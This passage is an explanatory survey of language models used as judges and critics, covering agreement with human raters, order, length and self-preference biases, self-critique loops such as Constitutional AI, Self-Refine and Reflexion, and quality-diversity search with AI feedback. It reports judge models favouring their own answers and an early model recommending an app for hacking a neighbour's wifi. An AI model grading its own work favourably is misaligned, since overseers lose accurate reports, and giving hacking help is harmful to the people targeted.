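Larger models chose better, and they improved significantly when they wrote out their reasoning first. The judges came close to preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels but didn't quite match them, even with 52 billion weights. Bai and colleagues predicted from the trend that still larger judges would be competitive.

This was strong evidence that written instructions could replace much of a very large set of labels. However, the test had only 438 pairs, and people at the same company had written them and decided which replies were better. A model could do well by learning what those researchers meant by "harmless", even if other people would have defined it differently.

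### What was new in 2022

Evaluators that learn from data are older than this. BLEURT, which Google researchers released in 2020, scores a sentence by comparing it with one that a person wrote. It combines a language model with further training on human ratings of translations, so it can give credit for a paraphrase that ROUGE would miss. BARTScore, from 2021, needs no human ratings. It scores a text of *m* tokens by how likely a language model finds each token, given a source such as the original article:

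score = (1/*m*) × Σ log P(token *t* | earlier tokens, source)

When a language model scores a summary by predicting its text from the article, the summary scores well if its wording is fluent and the article makes its content predictable. If the model instead predicts a reference text from the summary, the score depends more on how much of the reference the summary covers.

BLEURT and BARTScore can measure quality better than word overlap does, but users can't simply tell them what to look for. To judge whether a story's ending feels earned, BLEURT would need suitable human ratings to train on, and BARTScore would need someone to find a probability that corresponds to that quality. With a prompted judge, the user writes the criterion as a sentence. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 such criteria in English for labelling training data, and picked one at random for each comparison. Prompting made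 it possible for one evaluator to apply almost any criterion someone could state in words, though not necessarily better than a specialised metric would.

### How often judges agree with people

MT-Bench made this kind of judging popular in 2023. Ayyagari recounts that the MT-Bench study found GPT-4's choices agreed with people's more than 80% of the time. Chen and colleagues describe this level of agreement as the justification for using models as judges.

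In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in March and April 2026. They used 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, labelled with the answer experts preferred, and 350 items from JudgeBench, labelled with the correct answer. The table lists six of the judges.

| Judge | Agreement on MT-Bench | κ on MT-Bench | Agreement on JudgeBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
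| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.511 | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.489 | 95.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.465 | 66.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.457 | 81.2% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 0.451 | 66.7% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.406 | 64.5% |

On MT-Bench, GPT-4o from 2024 scores less than two points below the best judges of 2026. Strong judges may already be near the limit on this benchmark, because people often disagree about which chat answer is better and no judge can agree with all of them. The small gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that judges have stopped improving. On JudgeBench, the same models are 30 points apart, and GPT-4o's score of 67% is poor, since guessing would get about half the pairs right.

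The κ column (Cohen's kappa) corrects for agreement that would happen by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by luck) / (1 − agreement expected by luck)

If two raters each choose the first answer half the time, they will agree on 50% of pairs by luck. If they actually agree on 85%, κ is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. Norman and colleagues found much lower values on MT-Bench, and argue that plain agreement makes judges look better than they are. Luck can't explain the whole gap between agreement and κ, because their agreement figures leave out pairs that people called ties, while κ apparently includes them. The low κ probably also reflects the judges' trouble with ties.

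Judges do worse on questions they can't answer themselves. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) took reading-comprehension questions that a judge had answered wrongly and had it choose between a wrong answer and a right one. Llama 3.1 8B gave an average probability of 34% to its own wrong answers and about 41% to other models' wrong answers to the same questions. That is better than chance, but it still often chose wrongly. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and stronger models have fewer questions they can't answer. Still, a judge is least dependable on problems that are too hard for it, where an independent check would be most useful.

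Agreement also depends heavily on what the judge has to decide. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol sorted answers about facts into three categories and agreed with human annotators on 90% to 93% of the answers, with a κ of at least 0.81.

Model judges did much worse in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), where they and medical specialists made the same head-to-head comparisons between AI tools. The judges generally agreed with the specialists about the best tool but not about the order of the rest. The study measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.467, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 0.267, and GPT-5.5 averaged −0.200. If there are no ties, the judges put about 73%, 63% and 40% of the pairs of tools in the same order as the specialists.

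A language model judge can have low agreement with human experts because the experts disagree with one another. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a GPT-5.5 judge compared pairs of research reports, and its choices matched those of individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts matched one another 58% of the time. There were only ten pairs, and the 95% confidence interval for the judge's agreement runs from 54% to 80%, so the judge may agree with the experts no more often than they agree with one another.

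Some studies compare the judge with the experts' majority vote, which makes the judge look better. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) explains that a majority vote cancels out some of the individual experts' errors, whereas agreement between two experts is affected by the errors of both. Disagreements can also run in one direction. In the same study, Gemini 3.1 Pro differed from the majority on the completeness of seven answers and was stricter every time.

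### Close calls

A judge can also give different verdicts on the same input. Ayyagari ran each judge ten times on the same inputs, with the model version fixed and the *temperature* set to zero, which should make a model always pick the most likely next token. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 prompts, 4.9% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts still flipped between runs. The rate was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The likely causes are tiny rounding differences and other effects of how servers group requests, though Ayyagari didn't isolate them.

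The flips happened mostly in close calls. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, most comparisons always gave the same result, but the rest flipped about 40% of the time. These errors mostly cancelled out over a whole benchmark. The same candidates always beat the reference model overall, although some neighbours in the middle of the ranking swapped places.

In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three small models marked the same answers to 615 questions. They produced the same overall ranking of the three systems that had written the answers, but their rankings on individual questions were identical only 35% of the time.

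These results are reassuring for someone comparing models on hundreds of questions, but an improvement loop often relies on fewer comparisons. The judge may compare only the current draft and one slightly changed version, after which the loop discards the loser. Such pairs are likely to be close in quality, so a single verdict is a weak reason to choose. Repeated verdicts help with random flips, but they can't remove an error that the judge makes every time.

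### Order

Order bias is one such error. To measure it, researchers show each pair in both orders and count how often the judge picks the first slot. Norman and colleagues report the distance from one half:

position bias = |P(first slot wins) − 0.5|

When a judge prefers the same output in both orders, it picks each slot once, so that pair pulls the result towards zero. Ignoring ties, a value of 0.05 means that the share of pairs where one slot won both times is 10 percentage points higher than the share where the other slot did. A judge could also change its preference with the order on many pairs and still score zero, if those changes favoured each slot equally.

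On MT-Bench, the values ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.004, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.038 and GPT-5.4 0.083. Newer and larger models usually did better, but Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.125 even though it is closely related to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Flash was also among the most consistent judges when asked the same question again, so consistency alone is weak evidence that a judge is fair.

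The size and direction of position bias depend on the task. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), the same model compared summaries, and its verdict depended on their order for 329 pairs. It chose whichever summary came second for 273 of those pairs, and whichever came first for 27.

Claude Opus 4.6 had almost no measurable bias on MT-Bench, but *Tampered ML* (2026) found that when the model compared research designs, their order clearly affected its choice. Each pair contained an original design and a version with a deliberate flaw. Opus 4.6 sometimes chose the original in only one order. In 92% of those cases, according to another Claude model, its explanation for the correct choice identified the flaw. It could evidently recognise these flaws, but it still chose the flawed design when the order changed.

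Asking the judge to compare two summaries in both orders prevents a fixed preference for one position from deciding the winner. This doubles the number of comparisons and doesn't always identify the better summary. If the judge picks whichever summary comes second both times, a strict rule records a tie, even if one summary is much better. *Will the Judge Flip?* investigates whether the judge's internal activity during the first comparison can predict that its choice will change when the order is swapped, which might make it possible to repeat only the comparisons likely to change.

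### Length

Judges may also favour longer answers regardless of quality. Norman and colleagues measured this bias as the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, which they contrast with much larger effects in studies from 2023.

That result is good news if it holds up, but the number is surprisingly low, because fuller answers are often better and even a fair judge should favour longer ones somewhat. The result also comes from a single set of instructions for comparing answers. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found length bias in three of the four judge models it examined. Length bias therefore probably persists, though it may now be small in some settings.

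One statistical remedy is to adjust overall win rates for length, as in a version of AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares models' answers with a fixed model's. Ayyagari notes that this doesn't change the individual verdicts. It can make a ranking of models fairer, but it can't help a loop that has to choose between two drafts.

Training can target a judge's tendency to favour an answer for its position or length. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, used GPT-4o to write example judgements and kept those where it chose the known better answer in both orders. They also balanced the examples so that the better answer was equally likely to be the longer or the shorter one. After training on these examples and then on harder cases, their judge scored 92.7% on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs, compared with 87.0% for a general-purpose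 model of the same size. These scores measure overall accuracy, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from reducing either bias.

### The judge's own work

Counting how often a judge chooses its own output can overstate self-preference, because a strong model's output may really be better. Researchers therefore look at cases where independent evidence favours the other answer. Roytburg and colleagues point out that this still isn't enough, because a judge that can't tell which answer is right may choose its own by chance.

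They added a control. For each question where the judge's own answer was worse, they found another model's answer that was also worse, and compared the probabilities the judge gave to the two:

self-preference = average of P(judge favours its own worse answer) − P(judge favours another model's worse answer)

In each case, the judge compares the worse answer with the same better one. If the judge simply can't identify the better answer, the two probabilities should be similar. When Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to four earlier studies, about half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

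Some judges still favoured their own answers. On AlpacaEval, Gemma 2 9B gave an average probability of 43.5% to its own worse answers and about 21% to other models' worse answers. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the uncorrected figure fell from about 50% for the smallest model to 22% for the largest, but the corrected figure rose from about zero to 12 percentage points. The smallest model was nearly guessing, while the largest made fewer mistakes but favoured its own answers more. The labels for this test came from three other language models, so they may contain mistakes those models share.

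One possible reason for self-preference is that judges give higher scores to text that is predictable to them. A model writes by choosing tokens to which it assigns high probability, so its own text is unusually predictable to it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews studies that support this link between predictability and scores. It also cites evidence that judges favour models that behave like them, including models from the same developer. Predictability could explain this too, because related models may write in similar ways.

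Evidence on whether recent models favour their own outputs is mixed. The clinical study found marked self-preference in GPT-5.5, and *FrontierFinance* left Claude Sonnet 4.6 out of one analysis because the corresponding judge favoured its own work. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, GPT-5.6 Sol graded all four models, including itself, slightly more generously than the human annotators did. It rated 2.0 percentage points more of its own answers as fully correct than the annotators did, compared with 0.9 to 1.5 points more for the other models.

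Using a judge from another developer avoids having a model mark its own work, but it doesn't guarantee neutrality. Another option is to use several judges. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for using software tools, had models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic mark the same 1,000 tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked second with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, third with GPT-5.4, and fifth with Claude Opus 4.6, which is also made by Anthropic.

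## How written critique shows a model where to improve

A written critique names a fault, so it can suggest what to try next, whereas a judge's verdict only ranks attempts that already exist. In the CANDLE search, the program needed about 325 random changes on average to correct four letters. A critic who could write "the fifth letter should be L" would need only four remarks, one for each letter.

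That critic would have to know the target, but someone who criticises a summary or a program usually doesn't have an ideal version to compare it with. A critique may therefore describe a fault that isn't there or miss the real one, and a reviser who follows a bad critique can make the work worse.

### The summary that left out Minecraft

In June 2022, Saunders and colleagues tested whether models could write useful critiques of summaries. One question was about the setting of a story about a quiet king who did everything himself. The story ended with thanks to "Minecraft Steve", but the answer gave the setting only as a medieval kingdom. The critique was "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game." The revised answer included "in the video game Minecraft" and was otherwise almost unchanged.

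The models learned to critique summaries from a large supply of human examples. Labellers wrote more than 6,000 questions and summaries about some 2,000 passages. They also demonstrated how to spot a flawed summary, criticise it, judge whether a critique was helpful, and revise the summary with or without a critique. The researchers fine-tuned models to imitate these demonstrations, and repeated the process over several rounds as the models improved. A comparison model trained to follow instructions in general also wrote surprisingly helpful critiques, but less often than the fine-tuned model. Human critiques were substantially more helpful than either model's.

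The researchers then had people look for flaws in summaries, either alone or with up to eight critiques from the best model. With the critiques, people found about 50% more flaws and took slightly longer because they had more to write down. They criticised 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% alone. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but some were serious.

To check whether people were simply accepting bad critiques, labellers wrote misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Other people found that flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with critiques to help them. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 73% of the unaided criticisms valid, and 71% of the aided ones. The critiques therefore seem to have helped people find real flaws, although people still missed more than half of the planted ones.

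Saunders and colleagues also had models improve their own summaries. Each model wrote several critiques, chose the one it rated most helpful, and used it to revise the summary. It kept the revision only if it judged, by its own yes-or-no score, that the new version was less likely to contain a flaw. Larger models improved their summaries this way, but small ones gained little or nothing. When they couldn't keep the original, small models did exceptionally badly.

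It is less clear that the critiques caused the improvement. Revising a summary from a critique beat revising it without one only when the model had chosen the best of several critiques. When the model wrote eight revisions without a critique and kept the best, it did at least as well as when it revised from the chosen critique, and possibly better. Some of the benefit attributed to critique may therefore come from making several attempts and keeping the best.

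The last experiment tested whether models can put into words every flaw they can detect. A model wrote two answers to the same question, and the researchers chose between them in two ways. In the first, they took the answer that the model's yes-or-no score favoured. In the second, the model criticised both answers, a person judged how serious the valid criticisms were, and the researchers took the answer with the less serious ones. If the critiques expressed everything behind the scores, the second method should choose at least as well as the first, particularly with a person's help.

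Choosing summaries by score worked better than choosing them by critique, by about the same margin for small and large models. Scores also worked better on a logic task, but critiques worked better on addition and reading comprehension. Critiques did not clearly improve relative to scores as models grew.

One interpretation is that the models left relevant knowledge out of their critiques. But a model can also score an answer correctly without having found anything wrong with it. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it might recognise the writing style of a labeller whose summaries often have flaws. That would help it choose between answers but not write a useful critique.

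### Critique from a prompt

Later in 2022, in the first stage of Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues had a model criticise and revise its own replies without first training it on human critiques. They started with a model trained on human feedback to be helpful, so it also helped with harmful requests. For example, when a user asked how to hack into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app.

The researchers then told the model to identify ways the reply was harmful, unethical or illegal. The model wrote that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. They next told it to rewrite the reply without the harmful content, and in the new version it advised against hacking.

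The system had 16 such pairs of instructions and drew one at random for each of four successive revisions. The prompts included a few worked examples because the model sometimes wrote a critique when it was supposed to write a revision. The first revision almost always removed most of the harm. Later revisions kept raising the harmlessness scores from a preference model, but the helpfulness scores fell. The researchers warn that high scores from such models are less reliable.

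They then fine-tuned a model on the revisions, so that it would write replies like these at the first attempt. It was less harmful than the model they started with, but more harmful than one that people's judgements had trained to be both helpful and harmless. (The section on training on a model's verdicts covers the reinforcement learning that followed.)

Bai and colleagues also tried asking for the revision without a critique first. Small models' revisions were more harmful without a critique, but there was no noticeable difference for large models. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than the original replies.

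This is probably because the revision request already stated the criterion. A capable model told to remove harmful content can find it without writing a separate critique. The researchers kept the critiques anyway, partly because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect. Critiques help with this only if they are accurate and actually led to the changes.

### Seven tasks, one model

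*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea beyond harmful replies. The same model writes a first version, criticises it and revises it, using a different prompt for each step. In one example, the first version is a program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to *n* in a loop. The model writes feedback that the loop is slow and recommends the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2. The revised program uses the formula, so it needs only one short calculation even when *n* is a million.

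The prompts contain examples of feedback that points to a specific phrase or line and proposes a change. The model also uses all the earlier drafts and comments in each revision. The process runs for at most four rounds and doesn't change the model's weights. The table gives the results for GPT-4.

| Task | First version | After Self-Refine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replying in a conversation | 25.4 | 74.6 |
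| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Writing a text that includes a list of given words | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Making code readable | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Inventing an acronym | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Making code faster | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Solving maths word problems | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The rows use different measures, so the sizes of the gains aren't directly comparable. For example, the maths score is the percentage of problems solved, while the conversation score is how often evaluators preferred each version. Still, maths differs strikingly from the other tasks. GPT-4 had little room to improve in maths, but GPT-3.5 started and ended at 64.1%.

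Madaan and colleagues attribute this to the feedback. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the maths answers was that everything looked good. A solution can be wrong because of a single step that looks like all the others. When an outside source identified which answers were wrong, the gains rose to more than five percentage points.

Specific feedback helped more than generic feedback, though the gain varied by task. For sentiment reversal, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. For making code faster, the scores were 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8, so revising without any written feedback worked nearly as well. Madaan and colleagues also examined 35 failed revisions of code and maths answers. In 61% of them the feedback proposed an unsuitable fix, and in 33% it misidentified where the error was. Only 6% failed because the model carried out good advice badly.

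Self-Refine uses more computation than generating a single answer, so some of its gain might come from having several tries. In a test of this, people compared the refined output with four separate first attempts by the same model and still preferred the refined one to all four.

But some of the gains came from how the first prompt was worded. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) re-examined a task in which the model writes a text using a list of given words. The original prompt did not clearly say that the text had to include every word, but the feedback step pointed out the missing ones. In the original experiment, ChatGPT included 44% of the words at first and 67% after refinement. When Huang and colleagues stated the full requirement in the first prompt, ChatGPT included 81.8% without any refinement. Applying the self-correction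 prompts to these drafts reduced the figure to 75.1%.

When the model seemed to discover a fault in its work, it was partly learning what the task was. A fair test of self-critique therefore has to state the criterion as clearly in the first prompt as in the critique prompt.

### Keeping the lessons

These methods apply each critique to one piece of work, but Reflexion, which Noah Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps lessons from one attempt to the next. If a program crashes when its input is an empty list, the model might write "check for an empty list before reading the first item". The system stores this sentence and adds it to the prompt for the next attempt. This changes how the model approaches the problem without changing its weights.

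In their survey of verbal feedback, *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report that Reflexion solved 91% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark. They attribute this to verbal self-reflection alone, but Reflexion also needs a signal that an attempt has failed. In the programming experiments, Reflexion got this signal by running the code on tests the model had written. Such tests can be wrong, but running them still gives the model information it could not get by rereading the code.

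In Reflexion's question-answering experiments, the signal came from the correct answers. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on the same 100 questions. It got 49% right at first and 59% when the system used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. When the model had to decide for itself, it got 43% right after two rounds.

A bad critique in Self-Refine affects one output, but Tayal and colleagues point out that a bad lesson stored in memory can spread the same mistake to later attempts.

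Written feedback can also improve the prompt that a system uses for every task, as in GEPA, which Lakshya Agrawal and colleagues introduced in 2025. Suppose a prompt asks a model to find the total before tax on an invoice, and the model gets three out of five invoices right. GEPA passes the record of all five attempts, including the model's reasoning and any comments from the evaluator, to another model call. The output might include a diagnosis that the system confused two totals and a new prompt that explains the difference.

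GEPA then tries the new prompt on the same five invoices. If the score improves, GEPA adds the prompt to a pool and tests it on a larger set. Besides the prompt with the best average score, it keeps prompts that do best on particular examples, since one may handle foreign invoices well and another may handle discounts better. Later rounds can start from any of these prompts.

As in the unicorn loop, GEPA uses the score, not the critique, to choose which changes to keep. The user supplies the measure for that score, which here is the number of totals that match the correct ones. So although GEPA can find better instructions without anyone writing them, someone still has to know the correct totals or provide another way to score the answers.

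### Second thoughts about reasoning

In their main experiments, Huang and colleagues tested whether models can correct their reasoning without outside information. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and answered again. In one maths problem, a party had 16 invited guests and needed 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, a ratio that already allowed for people who wouldn't come. GPT-3.5 first got nine bags because it subtracted the absent guests and then also multiplied by 0.75. Its review identified the misreading, and it corrected the number to 12.

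Helpful corrections like that one were not typical. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on maths word problems and on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. For the last column, the system checked each answer against the correct one and stopped revising once the model was right.

| Model | Task | First answer | After two reviews | With correct answers as a guide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
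| GPT-3.5 | Maths | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4 | Maths | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4 | CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

Without the correct answers, every score fell. Some of the drops were small. GPT-4 answered only 200 questions in each set, so its drop in maths amounts to 13 questions. But GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 also got worse on both tasks, and Llama 2's maths score fell from 62.0% to 36.5%.

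The scores in the last column are higher partly because the system never lets a model change a right answer. Random guessing could also produce much of the gain. CommonsenseQA has five options per question. Once an answer is known to be wrong, the model could pick at random from the other four, and then from the remaining three if it is wrong again. This would correct half of its mistakes and raise GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9% without any useful criticism, compared with its actual score of 89.7%.

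Huang and colleagues conclude that the models couldn't reliably judge whether their reasoning was correct. On maths questions, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time, and when it changed an answer, it was more likely to make a right one wrong than a wrong one right. Asking for a review may itself encourage unnecessary changes. After one review, Llama 2 got 43.5% of the maths questions right when the prompt asked it to find serious problems with its answer, and 58.0% when the prompt asked it to verify the answer.

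Having several copies of a model criticise one another didn't solve this. GPT-3.5 got 83.0% of the maths problems right after two rounds of debate, which used nine responses in total, compared with 88.2% from taking the most common of nine independent answers.

These models are now old. Newer *reasoning models* write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and often go back and correct earlier steps. Developers commonly train them by rewarding correct answers to problems with known solutions. Such a model may check its own work well without outside help, but it learned to do so from an external check during training.

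Small reasoning models still seem to have trouble with written self-feedback. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, tested eight models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, three of which were reasoning models. Each model saw its wrong solution and the correct answer, wrote a hint that didn't reveal the answer, and then tried the question again with the hint. Accuracy rose by an average of only 4.4 percentage points, and the reasoning models gained no more than the others. Longer hints were associated with smaller gains, and many contained repetition or irrelevant text.

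Igitkhanian and Arakelyan argue that a model which can't explain its mistake when it has the correct answer is unlikely to do so without it. This is plausible, but their test also requires the model to write a hint that helps without giving the answer away, which ordinary self-correction doesn't. A model might find its mistake and still write a poor hint. The researchers caution against applying their results to the largest models. Neither their experiment nor those from 2023 can show how well current large reasoning models correct their own answers.

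### Ten rounds of rewriting

More rounds of review might help where one or two don't. *The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025) had GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash revise their answers ten times in each of 144 sequences, which covered arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection. In half of the sequences, the models received only their previous answer and an instruction to improve it without adding new information. In the other half, they also got one outside check in the third round, such as a calculation or a confirmed fact.

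The main measure was *normalised edit distance*, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into another and adjusts for length. A value of 0 means the texts are identical. In the sequences without a check, the average fell from 0.193 in the first two rounds to 0.087 in rounds six and seven, a drop of 55%. The drop was 84% for Claude 3 Haiku and 37% for Gemini. Accuracy in arithmetic and code stayed level or fell slightly.

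DeVilling interprets this as a structural limit, meaning that a model without new evidence can only restate what it has already written. The accuracy results do suggest that the extra rounds were wasted, but the limit is harder to establish from the amount of rewriting, because a writer who has finished a good essay also stops changing it, and the instruction not to add information made large changes less likely. Even so, only 9 of GPT-4o-mini's 24 unchecked sequences counted as levelled off under DeVilling's main threshold.

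The amount of change rose by 28% after the outside check, which is unsurprising because the models had something new to include. More rewriting doesn't show that the answers were better.

The theoretical argument is also too strong. A person can find an arithmetic mistake by rereading a page, without any new evidence, because they didn't use everything they knew the first time. GPT-3.5 did the same with the gift bags. Rereading can't supply a fact the model never learned, but it can sometimes help the model use knowledge it failed to use before.

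### A model trained to criticise and revise

More recent work trains models to give feedback that they can act on. Du, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *CriticGen*, trained one model to write a rubric for each answer, with an average of about eight requirements. A second model takes one requirement at a time, scores the answer against it from 0 to 5, gives a reason, suggests a specific change and rewrites the answer. For example, it might suggest inserting a step before the conclusion to rule out negative numbers.

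Du and colleagues report that 73.17% of the rewritten answers were better than the originals, 20.11% were unchanged and 6.72% were worse. Most of this success did not depend on CriticGen's training. Qwen2.5-7B, the small model they started with, already improved 69.49% of the answers, and Ministral 3 14B, a somewhat larger model without that training, improved 73.79%.

"Better" here means that GPT-5 gave the new answer a higher score on the one requirement the rewrite targeted. An answer could count as improved for clearer wording even if its conclusion was still wrong. GPT-5 also wrote CriticGen's training examples, including the scores, suggestions and rewritten answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro helped filter those examples but didn't judge the final rewrites, so CriticGen may have learned partly to match GPT-5's preferences. The original answers were deliberately mixed in quality,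 so many of them had obvious room for improvement.

A more informative experiment compared versions of CriticGen that wrote different parts of the critique. All versions worked from the same requirement and used the same 4-billion-parameter base model.

| What the model writes | Answers improved |
| --- | --- |
| Score, reason, suggestion and new answer | 73.54% |
| Score, suggestion and new answer | 60.48% |
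| Score, reason and new answer | 61.57% |
| New answer only | 62.35% |

The full critique added 11 percentage points, but a partial one was no better than none. Perhaps the model needs both to identify what is wrong and to decide how to fix it. In Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues found that critiques helped small models, but large models revised just as well without them. CriticGen's base model is small, which may explain why it benefited from critiques.

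### The faults self-critique finds and misses

Self-critique works best on faults the model can find by comparing the output with its instructions. In the story about the woman clearing out her father's house, a letter might arrive on the second page and never come up again. A model that rereads the draft for loose ends has a good chance of finding this one, since all the evidence is in the text. The same applies to a missing word from a required list or a rude sentence in an email, if the prompt makes clear what to look for.

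Other faults are harder for the model to find because whatever caused them also affects the critique. If the model wrote that the father's medicine comes as a tablet because its information was wrong, it will probably make the same mistake when it checks the story. If it favors endings in which a character gazes out of a window and feels at peace, it may praise the flat last page. A plausible error in a long calculation can also survive, although the model has a better chance of catching that one by working through the problem again. Tayal and colleagues conclude that self-correction gets worse when the critic shares the writer's blind spots, and that internal feedback cannot identify knowledge the model lacks.

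An external check can expose these faults, but the model still has to interpret the result. A failed test proves that a program did not do what the test expected, but the model may attribute the failure to the wrong line. Tayal and colleagues describe such misinterpretation as the main way critique based on outside evidence goes wrong. For the story, the external check might be a reader who says she lost interest on the last page. The model could not have learned this by rereading its draft, but it might respond by adding a car crash when the real problem was that the daughter never opened the letter.

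## Searching for good and varied work with a model as judge

The critique loops in the last section each revise a single piece. Someone looking for story ideas might prefer twenty good, varied drafts. Keeping the twenty highest-scoring drafts may not achieve that, because they can all be small variations on one that scored well early.

*Quality-diversity search* keeps the best candidate of each of many kinds, as the Sodarace experiments did with robots. A program could measure everything the search needed in those experiments, but the method could not be applied to stories until there was an evaluator that could judge both a story's quality and its kind.

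### One winner per cell

MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, is a widely used algorithm for quality-diversity search. It stores candidates in a grid, with one cell for each kind. Each round has four steps:

1. Pick a candidate from the grid at random.
2. Make an altered copy of it.
3. Score the copy's quality and work out which cell it belongs in.
4. Put the copy in that cell if the cell is empty or the copy scores higher than the current occupant. Otherwise, discard it.

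*DéjàQ* (2026) uses MAP-Elites to evolve practice questions for a language model. A fitness function *f* measures a candidate's quality, and a descriptor *d* assigns it to a cell. A new candidate *x*′ replaces the occupant *y* of cell *d*(*x*′) if *f*(*x*′) > *f*(*y*).

A candidate therefore competes only with others in the same cell of the grid. If noise were one of the grid's axes, MAP-Elites would keep the unusually quiet wing that an ordinary search discards, but someone would have to choose that axis before the search began.

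### One story, one round

In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (QDAIF), language models make the variants, rate their quality and decide which cell each text belongs in. To make a variant, the system puts a few existing texts into a prompt, and a model continues the prompt with another text of the same kind. A second model then judges the result.

One task was to write short stories about a spy and a politician. The grid had one axis running from horror to romance and another from tragic to happy endings. The numbers in the following round are invented.

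The system picks a horror story with a quality score of 0.92, in which the spy poisons the politician at a dinner. It puts this story in a prompt with two others, and the model writes a new one in which the spy falls in love with the politician but fails to prevent his murder. The judge answers three questions about the new story, and the system turns the probabilities into scores as in the earlier yes-or-no example.

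| Question | Judge's probabilities | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is this a good story about a spy and a politician? | Yes 0.72, No 0.18 | 0.80 for quality |
| Is it romance or horror? | Romance 0.63, Horror 0.27 | 0.70 for romance |
| Is the ending happy or tragic? | Happy 0.12, Tragic 0.68 | 0.15 for happiness |

The new story belongs in a cell for fairly romantic stories with tragic endings. That cell's current story has a quality score of 0.74, so the new one replaces it. The new story is worse than the poisoning story it came from, but the search keeps both because they are in different cells, and either can be the starting point for a later story.

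QDAIF uses narrower cells where the judge's probability is near 0 or 1. A judge's probabilities don't change evenly as a text changes, and small differences near these extremes corresponded to differences that people would notice. The judge therefore places each text in a grid that people adjusted to fit their own sense of variety.

### Opinions and spy stories

Besides the stories, the researchers tested opinion pieces about eating vegetables, with an axis from negative to positive. They ran each method five times for 2,000 iterations, with different random choices each time. They measured success by the *QD score*, which adds up the quality of the best text in every cell. The score rises when a method fills an empty cell or improves a text already in the grid.

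All the methods started from the same three hand-written examples for each task. The simplest kept these in a fixed prompt and generated texts from it repeatedly. A quality-only search kept the 100 texts that the judge rated highest and used those as examples. QDAIF got significantly higher QD scores than these and the other main baselines on every task. The quality-only search did no better overall than the fixed prompt. On the opinion task and the task with only the happy-to-tragic axis, QDAIF's best text more often scored higher than the best text from the quality-only search.

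These baselines were at a disadvantage because they did not use the axes that determined the QD score, so the researchers also tried a version of novelty search that measured difference along the judge's axes. It usually beat the methods that ignored variety, but still scored below QDAIF. On the grid with two axes, a version that also rejected low-quality texts came close to QDAIF in the later iterations.

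All these results use the judge's own scores. To find out whether readers would agree, the researchers had six co-authors and colleagues read texts without knowing which method had produced them. Two of them independently rated each text from 1 to 5 and said which kind it was, for example romance, horror or neither. The human QD score combines the ratings across kinds, so a set of texts scores lower if a kind is missing.

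| Method | Human QD score | Average rating | Agreement between judge and readers on kind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QDAIF | 0.772 | 3.900 | 0.833 |
| Fixed examples in the prompt | 0.767 | 4.133 | 0.800 |
| Keeping the 100 highest-rated texts | 0.650 | 3.533 | 0.633 |
| Random search | 0.606 | 3.300 | 0.733 |

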